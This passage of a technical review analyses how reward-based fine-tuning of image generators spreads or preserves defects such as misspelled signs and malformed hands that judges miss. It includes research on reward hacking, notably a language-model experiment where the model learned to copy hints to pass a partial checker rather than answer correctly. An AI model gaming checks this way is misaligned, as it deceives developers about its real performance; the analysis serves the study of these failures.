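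Random misses behave differently. Suppose the judge has a 30% chance of detecting any given misspelling each time, and deducts $2\beta$ when it does. Since the objective contains the expected reward, what counts is the average deduction, 0.3 × $2\beta$ = $0.6\beta$, and it applies to every misspelled image. The odds fall by a factor of $e^{-0.6}$, from 0.25 to about 0.137, which corresponds to a rate of 12.1%. A larger penalty lowers it further:

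| Deduction for a detected defect | Rate if the same 30% are always detected | Rate if each defect has a 30% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| $\beta$ | 16.8% | 15.6% |
| $2\beta$ | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| $5\beta$ | 14.9% | 5.3% |
| $10\beta$ | 14.9% | 1.2% |
| Unlimited | 14.9% | Approaches 0 |

A developer can make up for a judge's random misses by raising the penalty for a defect, but if the judge misses the same cases every time, the developer needs a judge that can detect them.

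Best-of-n selection doesn't have this advantage with random misses, because it scores each image only once. If it discards every flagged image, 14.9% of the remaining images are defective in both cases. If the judge detects no misspellings, the selected image is misspelled as often as any other image from the base model. That result holds without any assumptions about training or the KL penalty.

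### What the KL penalty preserves

*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) describes the KL penalty as an anchor that preserves the model's general capabilities, but the penalty also preserves the base model's defects.

Suppose tuning happened to halve the rate of misspelled signs from 20% to 10% and changed nothing else. The divergence from the base model would be

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.2} + 0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.8} \approx 0.037$$

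The objective would fall by $0.037\beta$, with no gain in reward to offset it. Further training would tend to bring the misspellings back. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes this pull in a simplified model of training with only good and bad outputs. If $\ell$ is the logarithm of the odds of a bad output, a KL penalty on the split between good and bad changes it at the rate

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = -\beta\,(\ell - \ell_{\text{base}})$$

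The farther the odds have moved from the base model's, in either direction, the harder the penalty pulls them back.

The pull is weak, however. Eliminating misspelled images from a base rate of 20% would incur a penalty of $0.22\beta$, or about 0.009 points of reward at the $\beta$ of 0.04 that Liu and colleagues used for lettering. A change to the network that eliminated every misspelling and also raised the score by 0.01 for an unrelated reason would therefore be a net gain. The actual penalty applies at each sampling step, where it may be larger.

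Two released Flow-GRPO models, one trained with the penalty and one without, show how the penalty can preserve a habit of the base model. The base model draws "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which the detector that serves as judge rejects because it classifies the toy as a teddy bear, a separate category. Zhang and Liu found that the model trained with the penalty still drew the toy, while the model trained without it drew an animal that the judge accepted on all 32 seeds. A person might well accept the toy, so this is more a habit than a defect. The model trained without the penalty also gave its images the same pale background, and its success rate fell by more than 10 percentage points on ten of the 553 prompts, compared with one prompt for the other model. "A white sandwich" succeeded 84% of the time with the penalty and 3% without it. These differences may not all be due to the penalty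 because, as Bhatnagar notes, the two runs may differ in other ways, such as the length of training.

At exactly $\beta = 0$, the odds formula no longer applies. Every mixture of top-scoring images then satisfies the objective equally well, so how often an unseen defect occurs depends on the course of training.

### When all the scores are nearly alike

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn a trivial difference in scores into a strong training signal. Suppose the judge gives the four baker images 0.701, 0.701, 0.699 and 0.699. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.001, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. These are the same advantages as for scores of 0.9 and 0.5, even though the gap between the scores is 200 times smaller.

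Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage". They show that the size of the update is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, and observe that preference models often give similar images for the same prompt tightly clustered scores. In their experiments, the judges' small biases grew into visible faults. Training with the judge UnifiedReward made pictures unnaturally dark while the scores kept rising, and training with HPSv2, an earlier relative of HPSv3, made colors too saturated.

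A defect with no effect on the score still gets no push on average, because zero divided by a small number is zero. But a penalty that looks negligible may still have a large effect. If the two images at 0.699 are the ones with misspelled signs, their advantages add up to −2, and a deduction of 0.002 points pushes against misspelling at full strength. If a quirk of the judge instead puts the misspelled images at 0.701, the push in favor of misspelling is just as strong.

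Dividing the reward by the standard deviation $\sigma$ has roughly the same effect as replacing $\beta$ with $\beta\sigma$ in the odds formula. With $\beta = 0.04$ and $\sigma = 0.001$, a deduction of 0.0001 points shifts the odds as much as a deduction of 0.1 does with unscaled rewards. This matters most late in training, if the scores within each group have become nearly equal by then.

Limiting the size of the advantages does not solve the problem because, as Wang and colleagues argue, it makes the updates smaller without changing their direction. They instead have a judge compare every pair of images in the group and use each image's win rate as its reward. On their own benchmark, they report gains of 5.84% overall and 12.69% on text rendering, so the method may help with misspelled signs in particular. It can't help with errors that the judge misses even in a direct comparison. It also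 relies on the judge to choose a winner between images of equal quality, and in the FOCUS benchmark, judges mostly preferred one of two images even when the difference was harmless.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The derivation assumes that training reaches the optimum, that the judge and the base model stay fixed, and that training can adjust the probability of each image independently. None of these assumptions is strictly true in practice.

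Bhatnagar tested the formula on the public Flow-GRPO model trained with GenEval's detector. If a judge gives correct images 1 point and wrong images 0, the formula predicts that the log-odds of a correct image rise by the same amount, $1/\beta$, for every prompt. Bhatnagar compared 32 images from the base model with 32 from the tuned model for each of 398 new prompts. The average rise was 1.80, which multiplies the odds by about six. But the rise varied widely between prompts, and random sampling could not explain 69% of that variation. Prompts on which the base model did poorly gained more than the formula predicts. A uniform rise of 1.80 would have made 61.5% of the tuned model's images correct, but 68.0% were correct.

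The size of the rise is also far from what the settings imply. Taken at face value, a $\beta$ of 0.04 gives a rise of 25, which would multiply the odds by about 70 billion. Bhatnagar gives three reasons not to read it that way: the KL penalty applies at each sampling step and not to the finished image, the detector gives partial credit, and training stops before the optimum. Score normalization also changes the optimum. Bhatnagar tried a formula derived for GRPO with normalized pass/fail rewards, but it fit the data worse than the uniform rise and predicted that only 49.9% of the images would be correct.

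These results concern qualities that the judge rewards, and they suggest that the formula poorly predicts how much such a quality will improve. Early stopping affects the prediction for an unseen defect less. If the defect is unrelated to the score, the average push on it is zero in every round, so stopping early should not interrupt any change.

One theoretical result does complicate that prediction. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a model in which training maximizes the expected reward by adjusting a separate number for each possible outcome. If outcomes $i$ and $j$ have probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ and advantages $a_i$ and $a_j$, then

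$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Suppose 40% of all images are warm with a correct sign, 10% are warm with a misspelled one, and both kinds have an advantage of +1. The logarithm of the ratio of correct to misspelled images among the warm ones then grows at a rate of 0.3, only because the correct sign is more common. Among below-average images, the more common kind declines faster. If light and spelling are independent and most images are warm, a misspelling becomes rarer if it appears in fewer than half the images and more common if it appears in more than half.

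Sinha and colleagues also observed this effect in an experiment, where GRPO concentrated on one of four equally rewarded regions of a grid. They argue that a KL penalty opposes the effect without removing its source. However, an image generator does not have a separate setting for each outcome, so it is unknown how strongly the effect applies to misspelled signs.

Replacing the judge changes the prediction more directly. If developers switch partway through to a judge that can read small signs, misspellings that previously had no effect on the score begin to lower it. The base model can change as well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of language-model training, describes a method called ProRL that periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the model in training. The penalty then no longer counteracts any earlier change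 in the defect rate, even an accidental one, because the new reference model already includes it.

### Repair as a by-product

The best objection to this argument is that a generator uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to fix one error can also fix another that the judge never penalized.

Zhang and Liu describe the mechanism. A training step on prompt $c$ moves the weights in the direction that improves the objective for that prompt, $J(c)$. To a first approximation, the effect on the log-probability of an image for a different prompt $c'$ is

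$$\Delta \log p_\theta(\text{image} \mid c') \approx \eta\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{image} \mid c') \cdot \nabla_\theta J(c)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the image becomes more probable although the judge never scored it. Zhang and Liu expect this when failures on many prompts have a common cause. A generator that pays little attention to the words "left of" will misplace cups and umbrellas alike, so successes with some objects can help with others.

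Bhatnagar's study includes 140 prompts about everyday objects, such as a pretzel or a sunflower, that the detector used in training cannot recognize. Two automatic judges rated 67.1% of the base model's images correct on these prompts, compared with 92.8% of the tuned model's. The improvement was largest on prompts about the relative position of such objects, and people confirmed it there. They judged one image from the tuned model for each of 19 such prompts, and 94.7% were correct, compared with 52.6% when a vision-language model picked the best of 16 images from the base model. The tuned generator learned to draw arrangements that the training judge could not have scored, such as a pillow to the right of a pretzel.

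Tuning can therefore repair undetected defects as a by-product, and the floor of 14.9% calculated above is too pessimistic when detected and undetected defects have the same cause. For example, penalizing misspellings on large signs may also improve the spelling on small ones. But the improvement can be slow and incomplete. Zhang and Liu trained a model on prompts about relative position, using 60 kinds of object and holding out 20 others. They then tested it on prompts for which the base model had produced no correct image in 32 attempts. After about 78,000 training images, the model succeeded 45% of the time when it had trained on both objects, but only 14% of the time when both were new. Training on another 17,000 images improved neither figure.

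In both studies, the judge penalized the error during training, but with other objects. An error that the judge never penalizes in any form is harder to repair. For example, if the judge is asked only whether an image matches its caption, tuning will remove a sixth finger only if some other rewarded change happens to improve hands. Rewarding general appeal does not reliably bring such benefits. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, a generator tuned with HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background when prompted for a two-dimensional vector logo on a white one.

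The gradients can also point in opposite directions, and then improving the model on one prompt makes it worse on another. Zhang and Liu did not measure the gradients, so their explanation rests on how well it predicts the results. It does fit the failures that remained after tuning. For "a black kite and a green bear", the base model draws the kite as a bird of prey. That misreading comes from a single word, so training on other prompts helps little. The tuned model failed on all 32 seeds too.

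## How a defect becomes more frequent without being rewarded

Tuning can make a defect more common even if the judge never scores a defective image above the same image without the defect. Some causes lie in what the generator draws, since a picture with more hands gives it more chances to draw one wrong. Others lie in how training changes the network. These causes need different remedies, and a developer can't identify the cause just by counting defective images.

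### More hands, no better drawn

Suppose the judge scores images higher when hands are visible but gives malformed and sound hands the same score. Half of the base model's images show hands, and 40% of those have malformed hands, so 20% of all images are defective. If tuning multiplies the odds of visible hands by nine, 90% of images show hands and 36% are defective. The share of all images that are defective (the defect rate per image) has nearly doubled, but the share of images with visible hands that have malformed ones (the defect rate per opportunity) is still 40%.

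The odds formula gives the same result. Visible hands become nine times as likely relative to hidden ones if the judge adds $\beta \ln 9$, or about $2.2\beta$, for showing them. With $\beta = 0.04$, that is less than a tenth of a point. Every defective image then has a weight $e^{R/\beta}$ of 9, compared with 1 for an image without hands. Images with sound hands make up 30% of the base model's output and images without hands 50%, so the average weight of a clean image is

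$$\frac{0.3 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 1}{0.8} = 4$$

Tuning multiplies the odds of a defect by 9/4, from 0.25 to 0.5625, which raises its rate from 20% to 36%. The judge has not rewarded the defect, because the same image with the malformed hand repaired would still show a hand and earn the same bonus.

Even a penalized defect can spread this way. If the judge also deducts $0.5\beta$ for a malformed hand, the rate per opportunity falls from 40% to 29%, but the rate per image still rises from 20% to 25% because the generator draws hands more often. Only a deduction above about $0.8\beta$ would bring the rate per image below 20%.

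A falling defect rate can be mistaken for improvement when the generator is only showing hands less often. Suppose hands appear in 50% of images and are defective in 40% of those, so 20% of all images have the defect. If the judge scores images higher when hands are hidden, and tuning cuts the odds of visible hands by a factor of nine, hands appear in only 10% of images and 4% of all images have the defect. The rate per image has fallen fivefold, although the generator draws hands as badly as before.

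In practice, tuning changes how many things in a picture can be wrong. McAllister and colleagues found that when they combined tuning with classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the prompt's influence, the main visible effect was slightly more background detail. In a picture of a bakery, more detail could mean more price labels to misspell and more hands to draw incorrectly. *GRPO-Guard*, a study of over-optimized generators, describes the reverse in a heavily tuned generator, which drew the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, but left out most of the surroundings.

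Counting hands and words as well as errors will usually expose a change of this kind, but the error rate also depends on which kinds of hands and words the generator draws. Suppose the base model malforms 20% of open hands and 60% of hands that grip something, and draws equal numbers of each, so that it malforms 40% of hands overall. If tuning shifts the mix to 80% gripping hands, the overall rate rises to 52%, although the generator is no worse at either kind. To detect a real loss of skill, a developer has to compare the rates before and after tuning for each kind of hand separately.

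### Damage from noisy updates

Tuning can also make the generator worse at drawing the same things. During pretraining, the training images determine a single best solution, so the algorithm corrects any change away from it. Reward fine-tuning has no such correction, and McAllister and colleagues argue that anything irrelevant to the reward can therefore drift.

In their account, Flow-GRPO makes this drift worse. If an image scores above average, training reinforces every random change the sampler made while generating it. Only a small part of each change is related to the score, but training builds the rest into the network too.

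This kind of noise has no preferred direction, but it can still do harm because random changes can damage a good generator more than they can improve it. If the base model never draws stripes across its pictures, random changes to its weights can't make stripes rarer, but they can make them appear.

The same point can be put as an approximation. Let $d(\theta)$ be the defect rate of a generator with weights $\theta$, and suppose that each of $n$ rounds adds an independent random change $\delta_i$ with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Then

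$$\mathbb{E}\left[d\Big(\theta + \sum_i \delta_i\Big)\right] \approx d(\theta) + \frac{n}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $d$. The first-order effects cancel on average, but the second-order effect grows with the number of rounds if the defect rate is near a minimum at the base model. That is likely for stripes. It is much less likely for a long word that the base model misspells half the time, where random changes could just as well help.

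McAllister and colleagues used neither the KL penalty nor classifier-free guidance in their main comparison. The reward combined PickScore, a preference model, with their yes/no question about the caption. With Flow-GRPO, the images slowly improved for about 500 rounds, and then grid-like patterns began to appear and disappear. There were vertical stripes at round 600 and strong horizontal ones at round 830, but the horizontal ones were gone by round 835. The style also changed, and at rounds 670 and 1,000 most prompts produced simple, cartoon-like pictures.

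The stripes appeared for almost every prompt at the same time, which suggests a change in the weights that all prompts share. Because the stripes later disappeared, McAllister and colleagues infer that the reward probably penalizes them, but only weakly. That is plausible, though random changes to the weights can also undo one another without a penalty. A developer could settle the question by removing the stripes from a sample of images and comparing the judge's scores before and after.

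The alternative that McAllister and colleagues propose starts two images from the same noise and perturbs each slightly on the way, so they differ in details but mostly share a layout. If $x$ and $\hat{x}$ are the finished images, training bends the generator's path in the direction of

$$\big(R(\hat{x}) - R(x)\big)\,(\hat{x} - x)$$

after scaling the image difference to a standard size. This always points from the lower-scoring image to the higher-scoring one. Every sampling step receives the same useful direction, whereas with Flow-GRPO close to half of the individual updates may work against the reward.

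Irrelevant differences between the two images, such as the spelling of a sign, still affect the update, but they add less noise per unit of progress. The paired method took 70 rounds to reach about the reward Flow-GRPO had at round 830, and it never produced the stripes, even after equally long training. However, its image quality seemed to peak at around 200 rounds, after which colors became steadily more saturated and the pictures less varied.

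*GRPO-Guard* traces similar damage to a fault in GRPO's limit on changes in a step's probability. In Flow-GRPO, the calculation of these changes was biased so that the limit never cut off an increase, which let through overconfident updates toward high-scoring images. The generators, trained on rewards for object layout or lettering without a KL penalty, lost fine detail and left noise in the finished pictures. Such noise should not lower the score from an object detector or text reader that can still find the objects or read the words. Human evaluators compared 100 pairs of samples and clearly preferred the image quality of generators trained with a corrected limit.

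Two experiments could separate drift from the other causes. One is to repeat the training with different random seeds, since a systematic effect should recur in each run while drift should vary. The other is to train a copy with the scores shuffled among the images in each group. The updates would be about as large as before but carry no information about quality, so any new defects would have to come from noise.

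### When errors and correct images improve together

A defect can also spread systematically because the network can't easily learn the rewarded behavior without also learning the defect. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes this for language models whose answers either pass or fail an automatic check. The theory doesn't depend on the outputs being text, so the baker's sign can illustrate it.

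Suppose the judge passes signs that read BAKERY or BAKRY and fails illegible scribbles. Every image is then correct, an accepted error, or rejected. Let $p$ be the share of all images that pass and $q$ the share of passing images that are errors. Accepted errors make up $pq$ of all images and correct ones $p(1-q)$. The expected reward is $p$, so it doesn't depend on $q$.

If tuning raises the pass rate from 60% to 80% and $q$ stays at 30%, accepted errors grow from 18% to 24% of all images and correct signs from 42% to 56%. Misspellings have become more common simply because legible signs have replaced scribbles. If $q$ rises to 40%, errors reach 32% and correct signs 48%, so there are still more correct signs than at the start. If $q$ rises to 50%, both reach 40%, and correct signs have become rarer while the reward went up. Proposition 3.1 in the paper states when this happens. At some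 point during training, the loss from the changing mix has to exceed the gain from the rising pass rate:

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

It is harder to explain why $q$ would change at all, since the judge scores correct and incorrect passing images alike. The odds formula predicts no change, but it assumes a KL penalty and independent control over each image's probability. Moya and colleagues trace how training proceeds without a penalty, in a model whose outputs all share the same weights.

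For each group, let $s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the direction in weight space that makes the group more likely. Call these gradients $s_G$ for correct images, $s_H$ for accepted errors and $s_N$ for rejected images. Training moves the weights along the gradient of $p$. Because the three probabilities must add up to one, that gradient equals

$$g = p(1-p)\left[(s_G - s_N) + q\,(s_H - s_G)\right]$$

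The logarithm of the ratio of accepted errors to correct images, $z$, changes at the rate $(s_H - s_G)\cdot g$, so

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big]$$

By Proposition 3.2, $q$ grows exactly when the sum in the brackets is positive. In the paper, a "hack" is an accepted error, which doesn't necessarily score higher than a correct answer.

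Hack bias is never negative. It arises because accepted errors contribute to the reward in proportion to their share of the passing images, so training reinforces the features that distinguish those errors. For example, training reinforces misspelling more strongly when more misspelled signs pass.

Leakage can be positive or negative. It is positive if the change that turns rejected images into correct ones favors errors even more. For example, large bold letters might make a sign legible but leave room for only five of them. It is negative if learning to write legibly also teaches the generator to include every letter. Negative leakage counteracts hack bias and can outweigh it.

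Moya and colleagues tested the theory on a contextual bandit, a toy problem in which a model chooses one of several fixed responses to each prompt. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct responses, 16 accepted errors and 16 rejected responses, and the model had only four adjustable weights. At the start, two thirds of its responses passed. Given the features of the responses, the initial leakage was −1 and the initial hack bias was $4q$, so the theory predicts that the share of errors, $q$, will grow at first if it starts above 25%.

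| Initial share of errors among passing responses | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Correct responses during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | Rise |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | −1 | +0.2 | Rise, then fall |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −1 | +1.0 | Fall throughout |

The pass rate rose in all three runs. The outcome also depended on the responses the judge rejected. Moya and colleagues kept the initial share at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected responses, which moved the initial leakage to +1 or −3. At +1, correct responses rose briefly and then declined, while at −3 they kept increasing. Two generators that misspell signs equally often could therefore develop differently because their rejected images look different.

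The same paper also considers a simpler case, a single prompt with one response of each kind and a separate parameter for each response. The ratio changes at the rate $(1-p)(p_H - p_G)$, where $p_H$ and $p_G$ are the shares of accepted errors and correct responses among all outputs. The more common of the two takes over, as in the model by Sinha and colleagues, so the threshold for errors to gain ground is 50% of passing responses. Shared weights can raise or lower that threshold, and in the bandit they lowered it to 25%.

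An experiment with a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, gave a more drastic result. The model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but only the last two digits were checked. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the same reward as answering correctly. Moya and colleagues first trained the model on equal numbers of correct answers and wrong answers that passed the check, along with some rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its answers to test prompts passed and 2.2% were correct.

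The hint makes this an extreme case, because copying is much easier than applying the rules. The theory also has limits that matter for image generators. It assumes exact gradients and a fixed pass-or-fail judge that never rejects a correct output. The result is local, so growth at one moment doesn't guarantee growth later. None of the tests involved images. A judge that gives correct signs even a slightly higher average score no longer treats the two groups alike, and a KL penalty would pull the ratio back toward the base model's. The closest match in image tuning is a single yes/no question with a clear verdict, such as an item on a checklist.

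If a defect spreads this way, the share of errors among passing images should rise similarly both across training runs and within each type of sign or hand. If misspellings increase because they tend to occur with bold lettering, training a second generator on signs with a fixed letter size should stop the increase.

### Goals that compete

The best-known argument that unrewarded qualities must suffer is a general one from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The paper considers an optimizer that can change several attributes of the world. People value all of these attributes, but the reward covers only some. The attributes also draw on a limited resource, so raising one leaves less for the others.

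Under these assumptions, if optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it a little, use the freed resource to raise a rewarded attribute, and get a higher reward, so the state would not be final.

In a simple example, a generator's images have two attributes, sign legibility $a$ and hand quality $b$, with the constraint $a^2 + b^2 \le 100$. The generator starts at $a = 6$ and $b = 8$, and the judge rewards only legibility. If people value the sum of the two, the total rises from 14 to about 14.1, when $a = b$, and then falls to 10, when $a = 10$ and $b = 0$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the same rise and fall in a content recommender that optimizes ad revenue and engagement at the expense of diversity and community well-being.

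A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing any incomplete reward eventually makes things arbitrarily bad. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Image defects fit this theorem less well than they fit the first, because a defect rate cannot rise above 100%.

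The assumption of a shared resource is the weak point for pictures, because spelling a sign correctly doesn't use up anything needed to draw a hand well. If a picture with a sixth finger gets the same score as an otherwise identical picture without it, then removing the finger doesn't lower the reward, and the extra finger didn't help the picture earn its score.

Competition is more plausible in how the generator makes the picture. Space is limited, so a bigger sign leaves fewer pixels for the baker's hands. Training often uses few sampling steps, and McAllister and colleagues and *GRPO-Guard* adjusted only a small set of added weights in their experiments. Background detail may also lower a detector's reward, since objects are presumably easier to find against an empty background. That would explain the generator that drew a dog and a table and little else.

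A good way to test whether a defect is necessary for a given reward is to compare training methods at that reward. If one method reaches it without the defect, the defect is not necessary. The stripes were not necessary, because the paired method achieved the same score without them. Another test is to add a missing goal to the reward. McAllister and colleagues found that combining the caption question with PickScore improved an independent measure of prompt alignment, the first goal, more reliably than using the caption question alone.

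Objectives can also compete within the judge. When McAllister and colleagues combined several objectives in one question, the easiest one to quantify seemed to dominate the answer, and training largely neglected the vaguer ones. Scoring each objective with its own question and adding the scores worked much better. If a single question asks whether the baker's picture has five loaves and looks natural, the number of loaves may decide the answer, leaving the unnatural hand unpenalized.

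Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the theorem's conclusion changes if the optimizer must keep every attribute omitted from the reward exactly as it was. A suitably chosen reward can then rise only when overall value does. A KL penalty is a looser restriction. It discourages the generator from making hands worse, but still allows it if the change raises the reward enough elsewhere.

### Fewer kinds of picture

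Variety seems to trade off against reward. Every reward that McAllister and colleagues tried made images for the same prompt more alike. PickScore did this fastest and the caption question slowest. At equal reward, their method and Flow-GRPO had lost about the same amount of variety.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain the loss with a simple model. They divide the images for a prompt into kinds, such as different compositions or lighting. If $w_k$ is the share of kind $k$ and $\bar{r}_k$ its average score, the share changes at the rate

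$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar{r}_k - \sum_j w_j \bar{r}_j\Big)$$

Any kind of image that scores above the current average becomes more common, which raises the average. Given enough time, only the best-scoring kind is left, even if its advantage is small.

When tuning makes one kind of image more common, the defects that occur more often in that kind become more common too. Suppose half of the baker images show the shop from the front and half from the side. Front views score 0.80 and have malformed hands 30% of the time, while side views score 0.78 and have them 10% of the time. The overall defect rate starts at 20%. As tuning shifts the output toward front views, the rate rises to 28% when they outnumber side views nine to one, and then continues toward 30%. This can happen even if the judge ignores hands, since it may score front views higher because of the light on the bread. If side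 views had scored higher, the same process would have lowered the defect rate.

A loss of variety makes defects uneven across prompts, but it doesn't by itself tend to raise the average defect rate. Suppose that for each of 1,000 prompts, 20% of the starting noises lead to a misspelled sign. If tuning then reduces each prompt to a single image, chosen without regard to spelling, on average 200 prompts will produce a misspelled sign every time and 800 never will. The overall rate is still 20%, but a user with one of the 200 prompts can't get a correct sign by trying again or by using best-of-n selection, because every image contains the error.

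*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if one image scores higher than all others, the best possible generator approaches producing only that image as the KL penalty becomes very weak. A judge with a finely graded score will rarely give two images exactly the same number, so a trivial difference in score can determine which image the generator produces, and therefore which errors it repeats.

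The loss is also hard to reverse. The generator learns only from images it still produces. Liu, Li and colleagues point out that once a kind of picture has disappeared from the samples, neither the reward nor the KL penalty provides a signal to bring it back. If the lost pictures were the ones with correct signs, switching to a better judge would not help, because every image in the group would have the same fault.

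The KL penalty is weakest in the early sampling steps, which determine most of the variety among finished images. It gives less weight to a change at steps where the noise has larger variance, and that variance is largest early on. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the variety, and they saw nearly identical faces and camera angles late in GRPO training.

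Some defects that recur across a tuned generator's images are rewarded. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) report tuned generators whose pictures are overexposed or repeat the same features, which they attribute to the preference model's bias. Their judge, HPSv2.1, gave high scores to glossy images that people would rate lower. Gloss that raises the score is a rewarded defect, unlike a malformed hand that recurs because all of the high-scoring pictures share a pose.

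A developer needs many images per prompt to detect this route, and must check how the defects are distributed across prompts. In a sample of 32 images per prompt, a uniform 20% defect rate gives about six defective images for each prompt. After a complete collapse, most prompts have none and some have 32. An audit with one image per prompt would miss the difference because it would find about the same total in both cases.

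### Passing a defect to the next model

A defect can also spread from one model to another when developers use generated images as training data. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, reports that the developers of the generator LongCat-Image attributed a "plastic" or "greasy" texture in its pictures to AI-generated images in the training data, even when these made up only a small fraction. These images also limited how realistic later fine-tuning could make the pictures. The developers removed all AI-generated images from the earlier stages of training and then used their detector of such images as one of four reward models.

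A filter stops only the errors it can detect. According to the survey, the most scalable filters score visual similarity and aesthetic quality without interpreting what the picture shows. Such a filter has no direct way to reject a sixth loaf or a missing letter. If 20% of the generated signs are misspelled and spelling is unrelated to the filter's score, about 20% of the signs it lets through will be misspelled. If these signs make up 30% of the signs in the next model's data and the rest are correct, 6% of the signs that model learns from are misspelled. This is a lower rate than the first model's, but the data set would otherwise have had no misspelled signs.

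Repeating the cycle could make the defect more frequent. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes models that learn from generated samples selected by users. If they train only on such samples, small initial biases grow until a single output dominates. Mixing in enough reference data prevents this and leads to the same stable outcome wherever the process starts.

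The evidence for this route is thinner than for the others. LongCat-Image shows that a visible flaw can pass from generated images to a new model, but the survey doesn't attribute that flaw to images that a model judge had approved. Wei and colleagues study selection by people, whose preferences change as they see more generated images. Researchers could test this route directly by training two models on images from the same generator, one on a random sample and one on the images the judge scored highest, and comparing their defect rates per opportunity.

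## What studies of tuned generators have found

To test these predictions, researchers have to give the base model and the tuned generator the same prompts and count the errors in both sets of images. Few studies do exactly that, and most of those use another model to count the errors, which may miss the same ones as the judge. In the results so far, images show the wrong number of objects much less often when the reward is based on object counts, but malformed bodies, objects and letters mostly seem to remain when the reward does not penalize them.

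### Malformed bodies and objects

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro, an open model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes a sentence. They tried four reward settings:

- the preference model HPSv2
- Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for the requested objects
- an alignment judge, which is a vision-language model fine-tuned to decide whether an image matches its prompt
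- HPSv2 and the detector together

Training ran for about 3,000 steps, although with HPSv2 alone the scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

Each reward mainly improved scores of its own kind. Tuning with the detector or the alignment judge made the generator match prompts better but lowered its aesthetic and preference scores, and tuning with HPSv2 had the opposite effect. HPSv2 also led to vivid, oversaturated scenes, while the other two rewards led to simple scenes built around the requested objects.

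Structural defects such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head appeared in all four settings. However, this finding rests on a small selection of images, and the main comparison shows only tuned models. Without the base model's images for the same prompts, readers can't tell whether tuning made these defects more common, made them rarer or had no effect.

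The study also measured how judges treat such defects. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images that people had labeled, each with one artifact-free image and one image with artifacts for the same prompt. They then recorded which image each judge scored higher:

| Judge | Artifact-free image higher | Tie | Image with artifacts higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
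| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| ImageReward (preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Alignment judge | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPSv2 scored the artifact-free image higher in 53% of pairs, which is no better than chance given a margin of error of about 7 points. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA scored the image with artifacts higher in about 60% of pairs, more often than chance would readily explain. The detector and the alignment judge each gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, so a group of such images would provide no training signal about the defect.

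The detector scored the two images differently in 59 pairs. It gave the clean image the higher score in 46 of them, perhaps because a badly distorted object is harder to recognize. In effect, it penalized some of the defects. The pairs are also imperfectly matched, because images that share a prompt may differ in more than their artifacts.

During training, the researchers also tracked an artifact score from a model they built to measure artifacts. None of the four reward settings raised this score meaningfully for either the 1-billion-parameter or the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. The flat score is the study's most direct evidence that the defects persist, but the scoring model ranks only 80% of the labeled pairs correctly, so it could miss a modest change in either direction.

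A broader measure gives a less uniform picture. WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require knowledge of the world, uses GPT-4o to grade each image's realism. The second and fourth columns of numbers show the effect of adding the artifact score to the reward:

| Reward | 1B model | 1B, artifact score added | 7B model | 7B, artifact score added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | | 0.547 | |
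| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| Alignment judge | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

All four settings made the small model's images more realistic. The larger model's images became less realistic with HPSv2 or the detector and more realistic with the alignment judge or the combination. Tuning doesn't always make images less realistic, even when the artifact score stays flat. Realism also covers more than structure, and garish colors may account for part of the decline with HPSv2.

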